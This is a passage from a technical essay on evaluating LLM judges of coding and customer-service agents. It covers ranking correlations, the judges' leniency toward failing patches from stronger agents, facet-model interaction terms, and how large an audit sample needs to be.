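Gerek and colleagues, who also work at Faros, seem at first to have found the opposite. They scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified and ranked the systems by their average score on only the failing patches. This ranking correlated at 0.968 with the ranking by tests. The correlation was the same when they used only patches that passed none of the target tests, which are the patches the audit used to reveal bias.

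Both results can be true because the 15 systems differ so much in ability. They solved between 25% and 79% of their tasks, and 73 of the 105 pairs differ by at least ten percentage points. Offsets of 0.05 or 0.10 rarely change the order of systems that are far apart.

Mistakes among the other 32 pairs are also possible with a correlation of 0.968. A ranking of 15 systems could have that correlation with five pairs of neighbours in the wrong order and two other systems, two places apart, swapped. Eight pairs would then be in the wrong order. If all eight were among the 32 close pairs, the ranking would be wrong on a quarter of the comparisons where a team most needs help.

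*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports a similar problem with customer-service agents. A judge's ranking of 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with a ranking by verified outcomes. The judge put the worse agent first in fewer than 1% of pairs that were far apart, but in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than ten points. Averaging four judges did not reduce that figure. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close to call cut the error rate on the remaining close pairs to about 15%.

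The high correlation in the coding data is also a sign of differential error. All failing patches have the same test result, so a judge that predicted only that result would give them similar scores regardless of which system wrote them. But failing patches from stronger systems scored higher. The average gap between a system's passing and failing patches was 0.480 for the weakest system and only 0.062 for the strongest. This error helps when ranking a broad field of agents because it raises the scores of stronger ones, but it is a serious problem when deciding whether to accept a strong agent's patch, because that agent's passing and failing patches get almost the same scores on average.

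Some of that bonus may be deserved, since a near miss is better than a hopeless attempt. But as Gerek and colleagues note, the test records can't show whether one patch that passes no target tests is better than another. People would have to rank the failing patches to find out.

### What a facet model would need

A facet model with one severity for each judge assumes that none of these differences exist. It needs at least an interaction term for each pair of judge and coding agent, and labels to estimate those terms. All three of Li's judges were more lenient toward stronger agents, and in a model fitted to their verdicts alone, the shared part of that leniency would appear as better code.

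It is less clear whether one interaction for each agent is enough. A falling Youden index does not settle the question, because a single shift in leniency can cause it. If a judge that accepts 90% of good patches and 50% of bad ones becomes one logit more lenient, it accepts 96% and 73%, and its index falls from 0.40 to 0.23. But in Gerek and colleagues' data, average scores on passing patches stayed between 0.77 and 0.88 with no clear trend, while scores on failing patches rose steeply with the system's strength. A single shift would have moved both. A model of such a judge needs two terms for each agent, one for good patches and one for bad ones, which makes it much like a model with a separate pair of error rates for each agent.

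The team also has to estimate these terms again for every new version, because reusing the old version's values repeats the mistake of the transported calibration. This is difficult for strong agents because they produce few failures. The best agent in Li's study solved 77.6% of the issues, so a random sample of 80 of its patches would contain about 18 failures. If the false acceptance rate were near 60%, its 95% margin of error would be about 23 points either way. A paired audit avoids this problem when the only question is which of two versions is better, because it estimates the difference directly. The interactions are more useful for finding out which judge is lenient toward which agent, as long as each agent has enough labelled failures.
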